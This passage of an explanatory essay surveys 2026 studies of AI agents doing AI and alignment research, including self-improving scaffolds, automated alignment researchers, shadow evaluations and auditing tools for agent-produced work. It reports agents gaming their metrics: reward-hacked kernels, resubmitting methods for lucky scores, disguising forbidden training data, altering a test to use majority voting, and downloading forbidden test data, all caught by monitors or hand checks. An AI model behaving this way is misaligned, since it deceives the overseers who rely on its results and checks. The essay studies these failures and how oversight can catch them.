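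The speed-up may have begun before Anthropic recognized it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic announced in a filing for its planned stock offering that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the company based this decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. On November 9, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the assessment concerned a single model and the announcement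 did not.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. One doubling isn't enough to establish that the acceleration will compound, since the doubling may be a one-time gain. METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information.

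### AI use across science

Most scientists use AI much less than the staff of an AI company do. In February and March 2026, Anthropic surveyed 1,260 social scientists and found that 81 percent had tried chatbots in their research, mainly for writing code and editing prose, but only 20 percent had adopted coding agents (*Coding agents in the social sciences*, 2026). These figures measure different kinds of use, since trying a chatbot once takes much less commitment than adopting an agent. Anthropic also sells coding agents, and more scientists have probably adopted them since the survey.

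Published texts can show AI use without relying on what scientists report. Lotz and Wenzel (2026), in *Research with AI Agents*, cite an analysis of word frequencies that found signs of AI use in at least 13 percent of biomedical abstracts from 2024. This method detects help with wording but not with data analysis, so it would miss a scientist who delegated the whole analysis to an agent and wrote the abstract by hand.

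Lotz and Wenzel also describe how they divided the work on their own article. Agents searched the literature, summarized papers and looked for evidence against each section's argument. The two scientists decided on the argument, wrote the draft, chose which papers to cite and read all of them. They found the search most useful because it let them survey a much broader field in the same time. The agents occasionally misjudged an article or got an author's name wrong.

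*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) is the largest study of AI's effect on what scientists work on. The researchers used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million natural science papers relied on AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and received almost five times as many citations. But research that used AI covered a range of topics about 4.6 percent narrower. The researchers measured this range by representing each paper's content as a point in a mathematical space and comparing how widely the points spread.

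These numbers do not prove that AI made anyone more productive. Suppose one scientist publishes six papers a year and another publishes two, and only the first adopts AI. Users would then publish three times as much as non-users, even if AI changed nothing. Scientists with large grants and many students may also be the first to try new tools. Comparing scientists with similar earlier careers reduces this problem, but a scientist may adopt AI just as she gets a grant or moves to a more active field.

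It is just as hard to tell whether AI caused the narrower range. AI may draw scientists toward questions with plenty of data, or scientists in those areas may have more use for AI. The study also covers decades of machine learning, mostly from before agents existed. An experiment would be more convincing, but MIT has disowned the widely cited 2024 paper that reported large gains from randomly introducing AI among materials scientists, saying it has no confidence in the data.

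Research proposals show a similar tendency. Lotz and Wenzel cite an American analysis in which proposals created with AI resembled previously funded ideas more closely than other proposals did. Applicants may have used AI to imitate what funders like, or cautious applicants may have been more likely to use it. Lotz and Wenzel also cite Terence Tao's worry that researchers will lose their sense of which questions are difficult if they can hand any of them to an AI. That would make it harder to recognize the few questions that could change a field, which Lotz and Wenzel think people still have to find.

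## Tests of AI agents doing AI research alone

Usage records show which parts of research people keep for themselves, but not how well agents would do those parts. Several teams tested this in 2026 by having agents do research without people. They mostly used AI research, because agents can run its experiments on a computer without laboratory staff. The agents did well when a program scored each attempt, but much worse when they had to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer.

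### How AIDE² works

AIDE² rewrites the scaffold of an AI research agent and keeps the changes that make the agent better at a fixed set of tasks. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* as two loops, in which one agent edits the code of another. They work at Weco AI, which develops research agents.

The inner agent improves ordinary programs. It gets a program, a way to score it, and a fixed budget for its language model and for running code. For example, the program might train a model to predict house prices, with the average error as its score. The agent edits the program, checks the new score, and repeats until the money runs out. It then submits one version, which gets a private score from a hidden test on new data. The tasks include machine learning, optimization puzzles like those in programming contests, and improving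 other agents' scaffolds.

An agent's grade g is its average private score over all T tasks:

g = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) / T

An agent with private scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 on three tasks has a grade of 0.7. The outer loop then treats the inner agent itself as the program to improve:

1. The outer agent reads the earlier versions of the inner agent and their grades.
2. It rewrites the code of the best version so far.
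3. The new version attempts all the tasks on the same budget as its predecessors.
4. If its grade is the highest yet, the outer agent edits this version next. If not, the previous best version stays in place.

The fixed budget prevents a new version from winning by spending more. The hidden test makes it harder to win by tuning programs to the score the agent can see. This mattered because about a quarter of the graded rewrites that failed on the hidden test had beaten the best version on the visible score.

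AIDE² changes only the scaffold. Throughout the run, the inner agent used Google's Gemini 3 Flash and the outer agent used Claude Opus 4.7, and neither model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training) changed.

### Seven improvements in eight days

The main run lasted eight days. The outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and seven of them raised the grade, from 0.703 to 0.778. The company's own commercial agent, which Weco's engineers had developed over two years, scored 0.749 on the same tasks. Two further runs produced two and four improvements.

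The starting agent always edited its highest-scoring program, so nearly all its attempts descended from a single draft. The final version divides its attempts among five styles of solution, such as a conservative one and an aggressive rewrite. Every fifth step, it takes the best program so far and continues it in a different style. It also sends the language model a short summary of past attempts instead of the full history. By the end of a run, this made its requests 7 to 50 times shorter, which left more money for further attempts.

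An engineer might well have thought of these changes, but would probably have removed some of the others. One new rule was meant to stop the agent from submitting a program that had scored well by luck, but Srikanth and colleagues found that it never changed which program the agent submitted on later tasks. They don't know which parts of the final agent account for its performance.

Another change repaired a test. One task's scoring script crashed on every test case if a single case failed, and the rewritten agent patched it. The repair was sensible, but part of the rise in the grade may have come from it rather than from better research. Four outside benchmarks, which had no influence on which rewrites survived, provide a cleaner comparison:

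| Benchmark (higher is better) | Starting agent | Final agent | Human-engineered agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contests (ALE-Bench) | 1,536 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| Machine-learning competitions (MLE-Bench) | 0.678 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| Research code (FML-Bench) | 15.0% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Weather forecasting (WeatherBench 2) | 0.262 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The final agent clearly improved on the starting one, but its lead over the human-engineered agent is less impressive. On research code, the benchmark closest to real AI research, the two were practically equal. On programming contests, the human-engineered agent was a weak baseline, since it did no better than the starting agent, which Weco had deliberately simplified. The weather result rests on one task with three runs per agent, but the final agent found nearly the same good solution each time, while the human-engineered agent's results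 varied widely.

A better scaffold can sometimes make up for a weaker model. With a larger budget on the programming contests, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 in the final scaffold, compared with 1,796 for the much more expensive Claude Fable 5 in the starting scaffold. On the machine-learning competitions, Fable 5 did about equally well in both scaffolds, so the gains from a better scaffold may shrink on some tasks as models improve.

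### Less reward hacking

The final agent also did less reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. Srikanth and colleagues had the agents speed up kernels, small programs that do one calculation on a graphics chip, and showed them only how fast each kernel ran by itself. The researchers then put the kernels into programs that train neural networks. They counted a kernel as reward hacking if it had seemed at least slightly faster by itself but crashed or lost more than half of its speed-up in the training program.

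The rate was 55 percent for the starting agent, 32 percent for the final agent and 39 percent for the human-engineered one, or about 21, 12 and 15 of the 38 combinations of a kernel and a training program. The three-case difference between the final agent and the human-engineered one could easily be due to chance, but the drop from 21 to 12 is less likely to be.

Nobody selected the rewrites for this behavior. One possible cause is an instruction that the final agent adds whenever it asks the model for code, along with a reminder that a hidden test will decide the score, but the experiment can't show whether this was the reason. The measure also includes kernels that simply didn't work well in a larger program, so it doesn't show how often an agent exploited the test.

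### Does a better agent improve itself faster?

Weco's human-engineered agent ran the outer loop throughout the main run, and the seven accepted rewrites changed only the agent it was editing. The improved agent never ran the outer loop, so the main run did not meet the first section's definition of recursive self-improvement.

In what they call the ignition test, Srikanth and colleagues had the best rewritten agent from the first 50 steps run the outer loop, starting with its own code. In a second set of runs, the human-engineered agent started with the same code. Each agent completed three runs of 50 steps. The average final grades were 0.780 for the rewritten agent and 0.782 for the human-engineered one. The rewritten agent got close to its final grade after about 20 steps instead of 40, but the results varied too much between runs for this to mean much.

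The growth model depends on this effect, because progress speeds up only if better agents find further improvements fast enough to outweigh the rising difficulty. The ignition test suggests that an agent can take over the outer loop without obvious harm, but it does not show that the loop speeds up. In the main run, the first two improvements came within six attempts, while the last two took 16 and 22 attempts, as expected if the easy improvements came first.

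People also made most of the decisions that normally require research judgment. They chose the tasks, the budgets and the grading method, and the agents could not change the goal. Weco has a commercial interest in showing that research agents can improve themselves, although it published the inconclusive test. An independent team could now repeat the ignition test with more runs, but Srikanth and colleagues considered this too expensive.

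### Agents that work on AI safety

Researchers at Anthropic have tried similar methods in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. One problem in this field is how to supervise a model more capable than its supervisor. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues studied a small version of this problem, in which a strong model has to learn from a weaker one that makes mistakes.

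The agents tried to maximize the "performance gap recovered." If the weak teacher scores 60 and the strong model would score 80 after learning from correct answers, a method that gets the strong model to 70 has recovered half of the gap, or 0.5. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two researchers spent seven days refining four existing methods and reached 0.23. Claude agents then reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

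The agents worked for 800 hours in total, whereas two researchers working eight hours a day for a week would have worked 112. The researchers also concentrated on known methods. The models were very small by current standards, so a method that works on them may not work on the models that companies need to supervise. Even so, the agents' lead is too large to dismiss, and at $22 per hour they cost much less than a researcher.

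Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), that proposing research directions was "the only meaningful role a human played in this research." A later study tested whether agents needed humans to propose directions.

### Ten known failures and 28 researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude agents retrain small open models to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and reward hacking. Five agents worked on each behavior in parallel and could read one another's results. They could not copy answers from a stronger model, and each method had about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

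The score was designed to prevent narrow fixes. For each of three to five benchmarks, the researchers measured how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed:

closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that gives honest answers 60 percent of the time before training and 80 percent afterwards has closed half the gap to 100 percent. The agents had to maximize the geometric mean of the fractions closed on each benchmark, which is zero if any of them is zero. A method that closes half the gap on three benchmarks but does nothing on a fourth therefore scores zero, although its ordinary average would be 0.375. The researchers also rejected methods that made a model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

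The leading method for each of the ten failures also improved behavior on a benchmark the agents had never seen. In most cases, the improvement held up in longer conversations with an automated auditor called Petri, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years of experience in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each, and Chen and colleagues then implemented the ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after about six hours of work on average.

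Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a fair test of ability, because the researchers never saw their results and could not revise their ideas. This was a serious handicap because an idea that failed on one benchmark scored zero, even if a researcher who saw the failure might have fixed it quickly. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability tests and scored above zero.

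The agents also benefited from luck, since their result was the best of about 150 methods. If 150 equally good methods have random errors in their scores, the highest score will be too high by about 2.6 standard deviations of that error. With four equally good ideas, roughly the number people proposed for each failure, it will be too high by about 1 standard deviation.

Chen and colleagues made a better comparison to test whether agents benefit from human directions. They started 30 runs with a human idea and 30 without one, and the two groups performed about equally well. On these tasks, people had already given the most useful direction by defining each failure and building benchmarks for it. The agents had also read human research before they began, so the result shows only that they didn't need one more idea.

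The agents explored a narrow range of methods, as language models did in the research on ideas and theories. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods trained the model on its own corrected answers, though their scores still rose. When Chen and colleagues accepted only unusual methods, the winning method did much better on one failure in the audit and worse on another.

A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model." In other attempts, agents disguised forbidden training data. None of the cheating that the monitor found produced a method that the study reported as its best, but it may have missed other cases.

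### A model that trains its successor

In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65 percent on the alignment audit, compared with 72 percent for the released version. Sonnet 5 used only about 2,400 training examples.

This is a real but partial case of AI helping to build a better AI system. However, the agent had optimized its data for the same kind of audit that measured its success, and the score covered only the ten chosen failures. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* acknowledges that such audits are only proxies for real-world behavior. Nobody tested whether the improvement would last through the extensive further training on other tasks that a model normally gets before release.

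The main study appears on Anthropic's website as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's own title is more accurate because it leaves out "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. Agents can't search for a way to reduce a failure that nobody has noticed or knows how to measure.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how agents working on problems that are hard to score might produce a convincing argument that the next model is safe, with an error that neither people nor other agents notice. An undetected error is worse than finding no solution, because the developers would release the model believing they had solved the problem, instead of knowing that it remains.

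### Two questions without an answer key

Most research questions have no built-in score for judging an answer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduced the shadow evaluations mentioned in the first section. The agent gets a question from an unpublished paper, so it can't look up the answer. The researchers who wrote the paper grade the result, and they have already spent months on the question.

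The tests used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about describing and controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a prediction model was built for. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model credits and access to GPUs for each paper's research question.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing computers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People fixed a bug in the scaffold, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing, but did not help with the research. The researchers who wrote the original papers gave the results 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

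Kirgis and colleagues identified five recurring problems in the agents' records:

| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| Poor judgment of what is good enough | The personas agent based its conclusions on a few hand-picked traits without justifying the choice |
| Uncreative responses to criticism | When AI reviewers criticized the experiments, the agents mostly added caveats instead of designing better ones |
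| Failure to start over | The table agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never found a new direction in the 110 hours it had left |
| Poor use of time and money | One agent declared its work finished seven hours early, just after its own reviewer had rejected the paper |
| Forgotten instructions | Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review |

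The table agent finally wrote a paper claiming that the kind of detector it had looked for offered no advantage. One of the original authors, Viet Nguyen, called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few unsuccessful attempts.

### What the agents lacked

The researchers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. The AI reviewer built into the system never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the researchers later made. But it listed the fatal objections alongside minor ones, and the agents treated them all as equally important.

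The agents did not decide that a particular objection was fatal and that they had to start again. Making that decision takes research judgment, in the sense used in the first section. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether to blame poor judgment, a lack of creativity or a tendency to get stuck on early conclusions. The task may also have contributed, since the agents had to produce a paper and could not report that they had failed.

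Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* suggests a possible reason. Language models have learned a great deal from what scientists have written down, but they lack the craft that scientists acquire over years of practice and failure. Scientists leave many failures unpublished, so the models' training data seldom shows what makes someone give up on an approach. If this is the cause, records of failed projects could be valuable training data. The annotated reading list *Agentic scientist* summarizes a more pessimistic paper by Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, who consider missing knowledge of failures one of several structural limits that larger models and better scaffolds alone won't remove.

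If a few bad decisions ruined these projects, a scientist might have saved them with very little work. Someone who read the table agent's notes after 14 hours could have pointed out that its experiments were too small to rule anything out. Researchers could test whether such advice helps by repeating a shadow evaluation with a second group of agents, giving each an hour a day with a scientist who hasn't seen the original paper. A large improvement would be strong evidence for Weston and Foerster's approach, while no improvement would suggest that agents need more than occasional advice.

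### How much two rejections can show

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. But bias is unlikely to explain the whole result. Both papers were over the page limit, and the one on personas had no figures in its main text. The AI reviewers, which had no approach of their own to defend, also found serious faults.

The small sample is a bigger problem. Before seeing any results, twelve of the study's coauthors estimated the chance of a favorable grade, and their median estimate was 30 percent. If that was the true chance for each paper, two rejections would happen about half the time. Even an agent with a 60 percent chance on each paper would be rejected twice about one time in six. The records of how the agents failed are therefore more informative than the number of failures.

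Kirgis and colleagues repeated the table question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold and saw most of the same problems. This agent did find and use a dataset that had changed in the real world, whereas the first agent had mostly added artificial changes to its data and tested real ones only at the end. The GPT-5.6 Sol agent also mismanaged its budget, but in the opposite way, spending the full $3,000 in just over two days and leaving almost nothing for the writing.

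No human team was given the same question and six days to work on it, so the study can't show that people would have done better. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have helped the agents, which left over half their credits unused. They also disclose that some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near.

The researchers plan to test more papers with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. The two rejections reflect what mid-2026 models could do, and a newer model with better judgment might pass without any other improvement.

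### Why accepted AI papers prove little

Blind peer review avoids the problem of graders knowing that an AI wrote the paper. In 2025, Sakana AI submitted three papers by its system AI Scientist-v2 to a workshop at a large AI conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the company withdrew it as agreed in advance. Intology reported that a leading conference on language research had accepted a paper by its system Zochi, though people had helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

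These successes are weaker evidence of good research because reviewers often disagree about which papers are good. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and another committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Reviewers also seldom have time to check the code or repeat an experiment, so a well-written paper can pass with a serious error.

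Agents can also produce papers cheaply, which lets developers try many times. If a weak paper has a 10 percent chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 of them has an 88 percent chance of getting at least one accepted. Sakana AI disclosed all three of its submissions. Without such disclosure, readers can't tell whether an acceptance reflects the quality of the system or the number of papers submitted.

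Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, dealt with this problem by reporting every run. His system chose its own questions and completed five papers on a laptop without research input from people. AI reviewers judged all five at or near the standard of a workshop paper, but they read only the papers. The runs show that an agent can choose a question and complete a project.

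AI reviewers can be far too generous. Agents4Science found this when it compared their scores with experts' scores. In the shadow evaluations, one outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts of the papers that the human experts later rejected. Both agents mentioned this favorable review in their final reports.

### One system with and without people

The best-documented project that combined people and agents on an open AI question comes from Sakana AI. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can work with researchers or alone. One agent writes a hypothesis, a plan and the conditions a valid test must meet, and another runs the experiments. Several of these pairs work in parallel and share what they learn. Other agents then test the winning method and write a paper.

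In the collaborative project, researchers chose error diffusion, an old way of training neural networks without passing errors backwards through the network, which is the usual method. They also chose the benchmarks and set the initial conditions for a valid result. One was that the agents could not secretly use the usual method, which would have produced good scores but defeated the purpose. The agents extended error diffusion from two categories to many and found ways to make its training more stable. The researchers then moved the project to tasks in which a program learns by trial and error.

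Before submitting the paper to ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life, the researchers checked the code, results and references. They inserted 664 words into a manuscript of about 3,800 and deleted 405. Word counts are a poor measure of how much such changes matter. The researchers changed a claim that the new method "significantly exceeds" the standard one to say that it "performs on par with" it. They also added a reference to the original work on error diffusion, which the agents had left out. The conference accepted the paper as a talk, with one strong accept, one weak accept and one weak reject.

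Without people, the system completed 70 projects on five other tasks. An AI reviewer scored the papers, and no outside expert reviewed them. In separate case studies, the agents found a much better way for a language model to retrieve facts from long documents, and a new optimization method that Sakana AI has released. They also improved a program for training a model in mathematics, which raised the model's test accuracy from 47.8 to 68.0 percent. But Lange and colleagues point out that this gain came from combining known techniques.

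The collaborative and autonomous research had different topics and reviewers, so the accepted paper can't show that collaboration produced better research. It would help to have independent experts assess the unedited and edited versions of the same paper without knowing which is which. They would also need the code, since they can't tell from the text alone whether the claim "significantly exceeds" is true.

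Lange and colleagues think that agents should screen many directions using few resources and that people should then develop the most promising ones. This division of labor is sensible if the screening scores can be trusted, but some scores in the mathematics project could not be. In two of three runs with one combination of model and scaffold, the agent changed the test so that the trained model answered each question several times and submitted its most common answer. This raises accuracy even if the training is no better.

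The instructions were to improve training, but they did not require the test to stay the same, so the automatic checks passed the altered programs. The researchers discovered the change only when they checked the results by hand. When they excluded those programs, the same combination still reached high scores faster than the others.

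## Whether people can check and steer research done with agents

Lange and colleagues checked the results by hand and found that an agent had altered its own test. Weston and Foerster's claim that joint research is safer depends on people routinely doing such checks and being able to change course when something is wrong. Agents make both harder because they produce more than people can read and can leave people thinking they understand it.

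### Forty analyses and ten checks

Suppose that agents give a scientist 40 analyses a week and she has time to check ten of them properly. Eight of the 40 contain a serious error, and she always recognizes an error when she checks for it. What she ends up using depends on how she spends the ten checks:

| What the scientist does | Wrong analyses in use | Sound analyses in use |
|---|---|---|
| Uses all 40 unchecked | 8 | 32 |
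| Checks ten at random, uses the rest unchecked | 6 on average | 32 |
| Checks the ten that a program flags, uses the rest unchecked | 2 | 32 |
| Uses only ten that she has checked | 0 | 8 on average |

Random sampling gives her a fair estimate of how often the agents go wrong, but it removes few errors. In about 8 percent of weeks, all ten analyses in her sample will be sound, so she will see no problem.

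The third row assumes that the program flags six of the eight wrong analyses and four sound ones. This is a large improvement, but she no longer looks at the 30 analyses that the program passed, so she can't tell how many errors it misses. If she moved two of her weekly checks to that group, she would find a missed error about once every seven or eight weeks.

If she uses only the analyses she has checked, she keeps out every error but also discards 24 sound analyses. That loss may be small if she can pick the ten questions that matter most, but it is large if she used agents in order to screen many possibilities.

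Careless writing used to help readers decide what to distrust. Kostakos (2026) argues in *Ignore the Writing* that reviewers treated clear prose as a sign of clear thinking and months of effort, which was harmless until language models made good writing easy to produce.

### Review at a software company

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its developers to use AI to double their output of code changes within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per developer roughly doubled. Total changes grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle.

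| Share of code changes with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |

The percentages understate the growth in unreviewed changes because the total number of changes also grew. Of every 100 changes before, about 11 had no human review. By the end, there were 310 changes for every 100 before, and about 99 of those 310 had no human review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

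Code quality did not visibly suffer. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a repair than with a new feature. Perhaps human reviews had never caught many serious defects, automated reviews caught them just as well, or the defects will take longer to appear. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly, and they point out that their measures miss outages and code that is hard to maintain. Automated review also doesn't teach colleagues how a program works, as human review does.

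The study covers one company that was unusually keen on AI, and the trends in review have no comparison group. Errors can also be harder to detect in research than in software, because faulty code often crashes or annoys a customer, while a faulty analysis can sit unnoticed in a paper for years.

### A research sprint with too much to read

*We Ran a Research Sprint with AI* (Sankaran and Banerjee, 2026) describes a similar problem among researchers. Twelve AI researchers at Microsoft, in three teams of four, had 100 minutes to produce an empirical paper with any of several AI tools. A silent observer in each team noted what happened to the AI's output. In the 33 recorded interactions, the teams accepted one result unchanged and modified five. The observers recorded no decision for the other 27.

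This does not prove that the teams used 27 results without checking them, because people may have decided in private or the observers may have been too busy to record it. The participants' accounts are stronger evidence. All three teams complained that they could not absorb what the AI produced, and two admitted that they had kept going instead of ensuring quality. One team decided after about half an hour to design its experiment without AI.

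Each researcher also worked with the AI in a separate conversation that teammates could not see. One team received a summary drafted by Claude that was full of unexplained acronyms. Another wrote that AI was a "multiplier for personal work not team work." Sankaran and Banerjee asked the teams what they would change. The teams wanted to work through the stages together, one after another, and nobody wanted a stronger model.

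The deadline may have caused much of this, since 100 minutes is very little time for a paper and nobody ran the same sprint without AI. The sprint is still a reason not to count each team member as a separate safeguard, because when four researchers each supervise an agent alone, only one person checks each piece of work.

### Checking the record instead of the report

Besides giving people more time, another remedy is to give them better evidence. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested whether a language model could detect four kinds of flaw in research by AI systems, including data leakage, in which information from the test gets into the training. The model did about as well as chance when it had only the finished paper, but much better on all four flaws when it also had the logs and code.

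Reports can also hide how an agent reached its conclusion. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* describes chemistry tasks in which researchers went through agents' work step by step and found that agents had ignored the results of their own experiments. Readers could not have known this from a correct final answer alone.

But the records are usually too long for people to read, as Lotz and Wenzel point out, and a model's account of its own reasoning doesn't reliably describe how it got its answer. Lotz and Wenzel suggest validating tools that do a fixed task, such as a program that analyzes images, the way hospitals validate laboratory equipment. A person would then only have to check how the agent combined the tools. This works less well when every project needs a new combination.

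*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets other agents search the record. The system tests one hypothesis per round. A director agent requests analyses and literature searches from other agents, up to a fixed number per round. After every request, the system saves a checkpoint with the agents' conversations and results, and it keeps every version of the code. Between rounds, the scientist can accept one of several proposed hypotheses, edit it or write a new one. Before deciding, she can question an audit agent, which reads the whole record but can't alter it.

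In one run without a scientist, the agents downloaded test data that they were supposed to avoid. An audit agent traced the suspicious results to the round in which this happened, and the researchers restored the last clean checkpoint, tightened the restrictions and continued from there. Without the checkpoint, the researchers might have had to discard the whole project or guess which results were still good.

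### Fourteen times as many errors

Queen and colleagues report that scientists with audit agents found 14 times as many valid errors as scientists who reviewed the work by hand. The eight participants, all with a background in machine learning, had up to an hour to review a paper that agents had written about predicting the effects of protein mutations. The researchers had inserted 36 errors into the paper, after excluding those that seemed too obvious or nearly impossible to find.

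Four participants received the paper and the code, and could not use any AI. The other four also received the checkpoints and an audit agent. People with the audit agent found an average of 3.5 of the inserted errors (14 in total), while people without it found an average of 0.25 (one in total). If the group without AI had found two more, the ratio would have fallen from 14 to less than five.

The direction of the result is believable, but the baseline was weak because that group reviewed the research without AI. Few scientists who use agents for research would review it that way, and an ordinary coding agent might have found many of the same errors. Some of the errors were also misstatements of what was in the agents' logs, which only one group could see. A third group with the paper, the code and a standard coding agent would show how much the checkpoints and audit agent add.

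Even with help, participants found only about a tenth of the inserted errors in an hour. They also reported 19 findings that matched none of the inserted errors, which may have been false alarms or real flaws that were already there.

In a larger automated test, auditors examined sets of 50 claims, half of which the researchers had falsified. The test used F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when an auditor misses errors or raises false alarms. The best auditor scored 0.965 with access to the record and 0.268 with only the report. It did worse on the records of two other research systems, where the evidence was harder to locate. In one of these systems, the report left out a warning about using the same data to choose a model and to judge it. A reader could not have detected the omission from the report alone, and all three audits of the affected claim also missed it because the evidence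 was scattered over several experiments.

### When the auditor has the same blind spots

These tests can't show what happens when the auditor and the researcher make the same mistake. An inserted error contradicts the record, so an auditor can find it by comparing the two. If an agent misunderstands something from the start, the record and the report will contain the same error, and comparing them won't reveal it.

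In the example with 40 analyses, the program missed two of the eight errors, or a quarter. If a second program also misses a quarter of errors, independently of the first, only one error gets past both every two weeks on average. If the two errors come from a misconception that all such programs share, both get through every week no matter how many programs the laboratory adds. Shi, Christ and colleagues found that two language models make more similar errors than a person and a model do, which suggests that laboratories should expect programs to share some errors.

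Peer review offers more direct evidence. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9 percent of the time, compared with 3.4 percent for two people and 5.1 percent for a person and an AI. Of the points that only AI reviewers raised, 81.8 percent were correct. One AI reviewer therefore seems to differ from a human reviewer about as much as a second person would, but a second and third AI add less. The study measured overlap in what reviewers noticed, and overlap in what they missed could be larger or smaller.

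*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey from a trial of AI reviews at AAAI-26, a large AI conference. Of those surveyed, 53.9 percent found the AI reviews useful, but 49.4 percent thought the AI had missed points that a person would probably have caught. These are opinions, and some respondents were authors judging reviews of their own papers.

People don't remove every blind spot either. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the example of breast cancer screening, where lesions that are difficult for radiologists are often difficult for AI too. The paper recommends testing clinicians and models on the same cases and counting how often both fail. A laboratory could test its scientists and audit agents the same way. If they mostly miss different errors, a human check is worth the time even when the scientist finds fewer errors than the agent.

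Queen and colleagues used auditors from OpenAI to check research that Claude models had done, which probably reduced the overlap. In one of their projects, the agents had grouped genes into families by the first letters of their names, so that every gene starting with "CD" counted as a relative of the others. A biologist would see at once that this makes no sense, but only if she knew the agents had done it. An audit exposed the mistake after the research had finished, when it had already compromised the conclusion of a whole round.

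### Illusions of understanding

A scientist may also feel no need to check. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, Messeri and Crockett (2024) argue that AI can lead scientists to believe they understand more than they do. They reason that nobody can know everything, so people rely on what others know, which works as long as they keep track of who knows what and whom to trust. Earlier experiments found that people trust AI more when a task seems objective and their workload is heavy, which describes much of science.

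Messeri and Crockett describe three ways this trust can mislead scientists. A scientist may think she could explain something herself when she has only read an explanation of it. She may believe she is considering every testable hypothesis when she is considering only those that AI tools can test. Or she may think the AI has no point of view, although it reflects its training data and its developers' choices. If many scientists make these mistakes, a field can narrow without anyone in it noticing.

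They do not think better models will solve the problem, and expect that more convincing ones could make it worse. This is plausible, because a scientist whose agent is nearly always right rarely gets a reminder that she doesn't understand its work. But their article argues the point without an experiment. AI is also not the only cause of the problem. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (2026) ran 2,301 simulations of scientific communities and found that the scientists in them overestimated how well their theories worked, more so on complex problems. This happened even when they did not learn from one another.

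Some later experiments fit the argument. Renstrom (2026) describes one in which people answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test. Those who used AI scored three points higher on average than those who did not, but overestimated their scores by four points. PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* reports that high and low scorers overestimated by similar amounts, and that the AI did better alone than people did with it.

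Slashdot's *Study Finds LLM Users Have Weaker Understanding After Research* reports that in four experiments with more than 4,500 participants, people who researched a topic with a language model spent less time on it and showed weaker understanding than people who used a search engine. The effect may be smaller in scientific research, because participants looking up topics such as vegetable gardening have less reason to make an effort than scientists whose reputations depend on the result.

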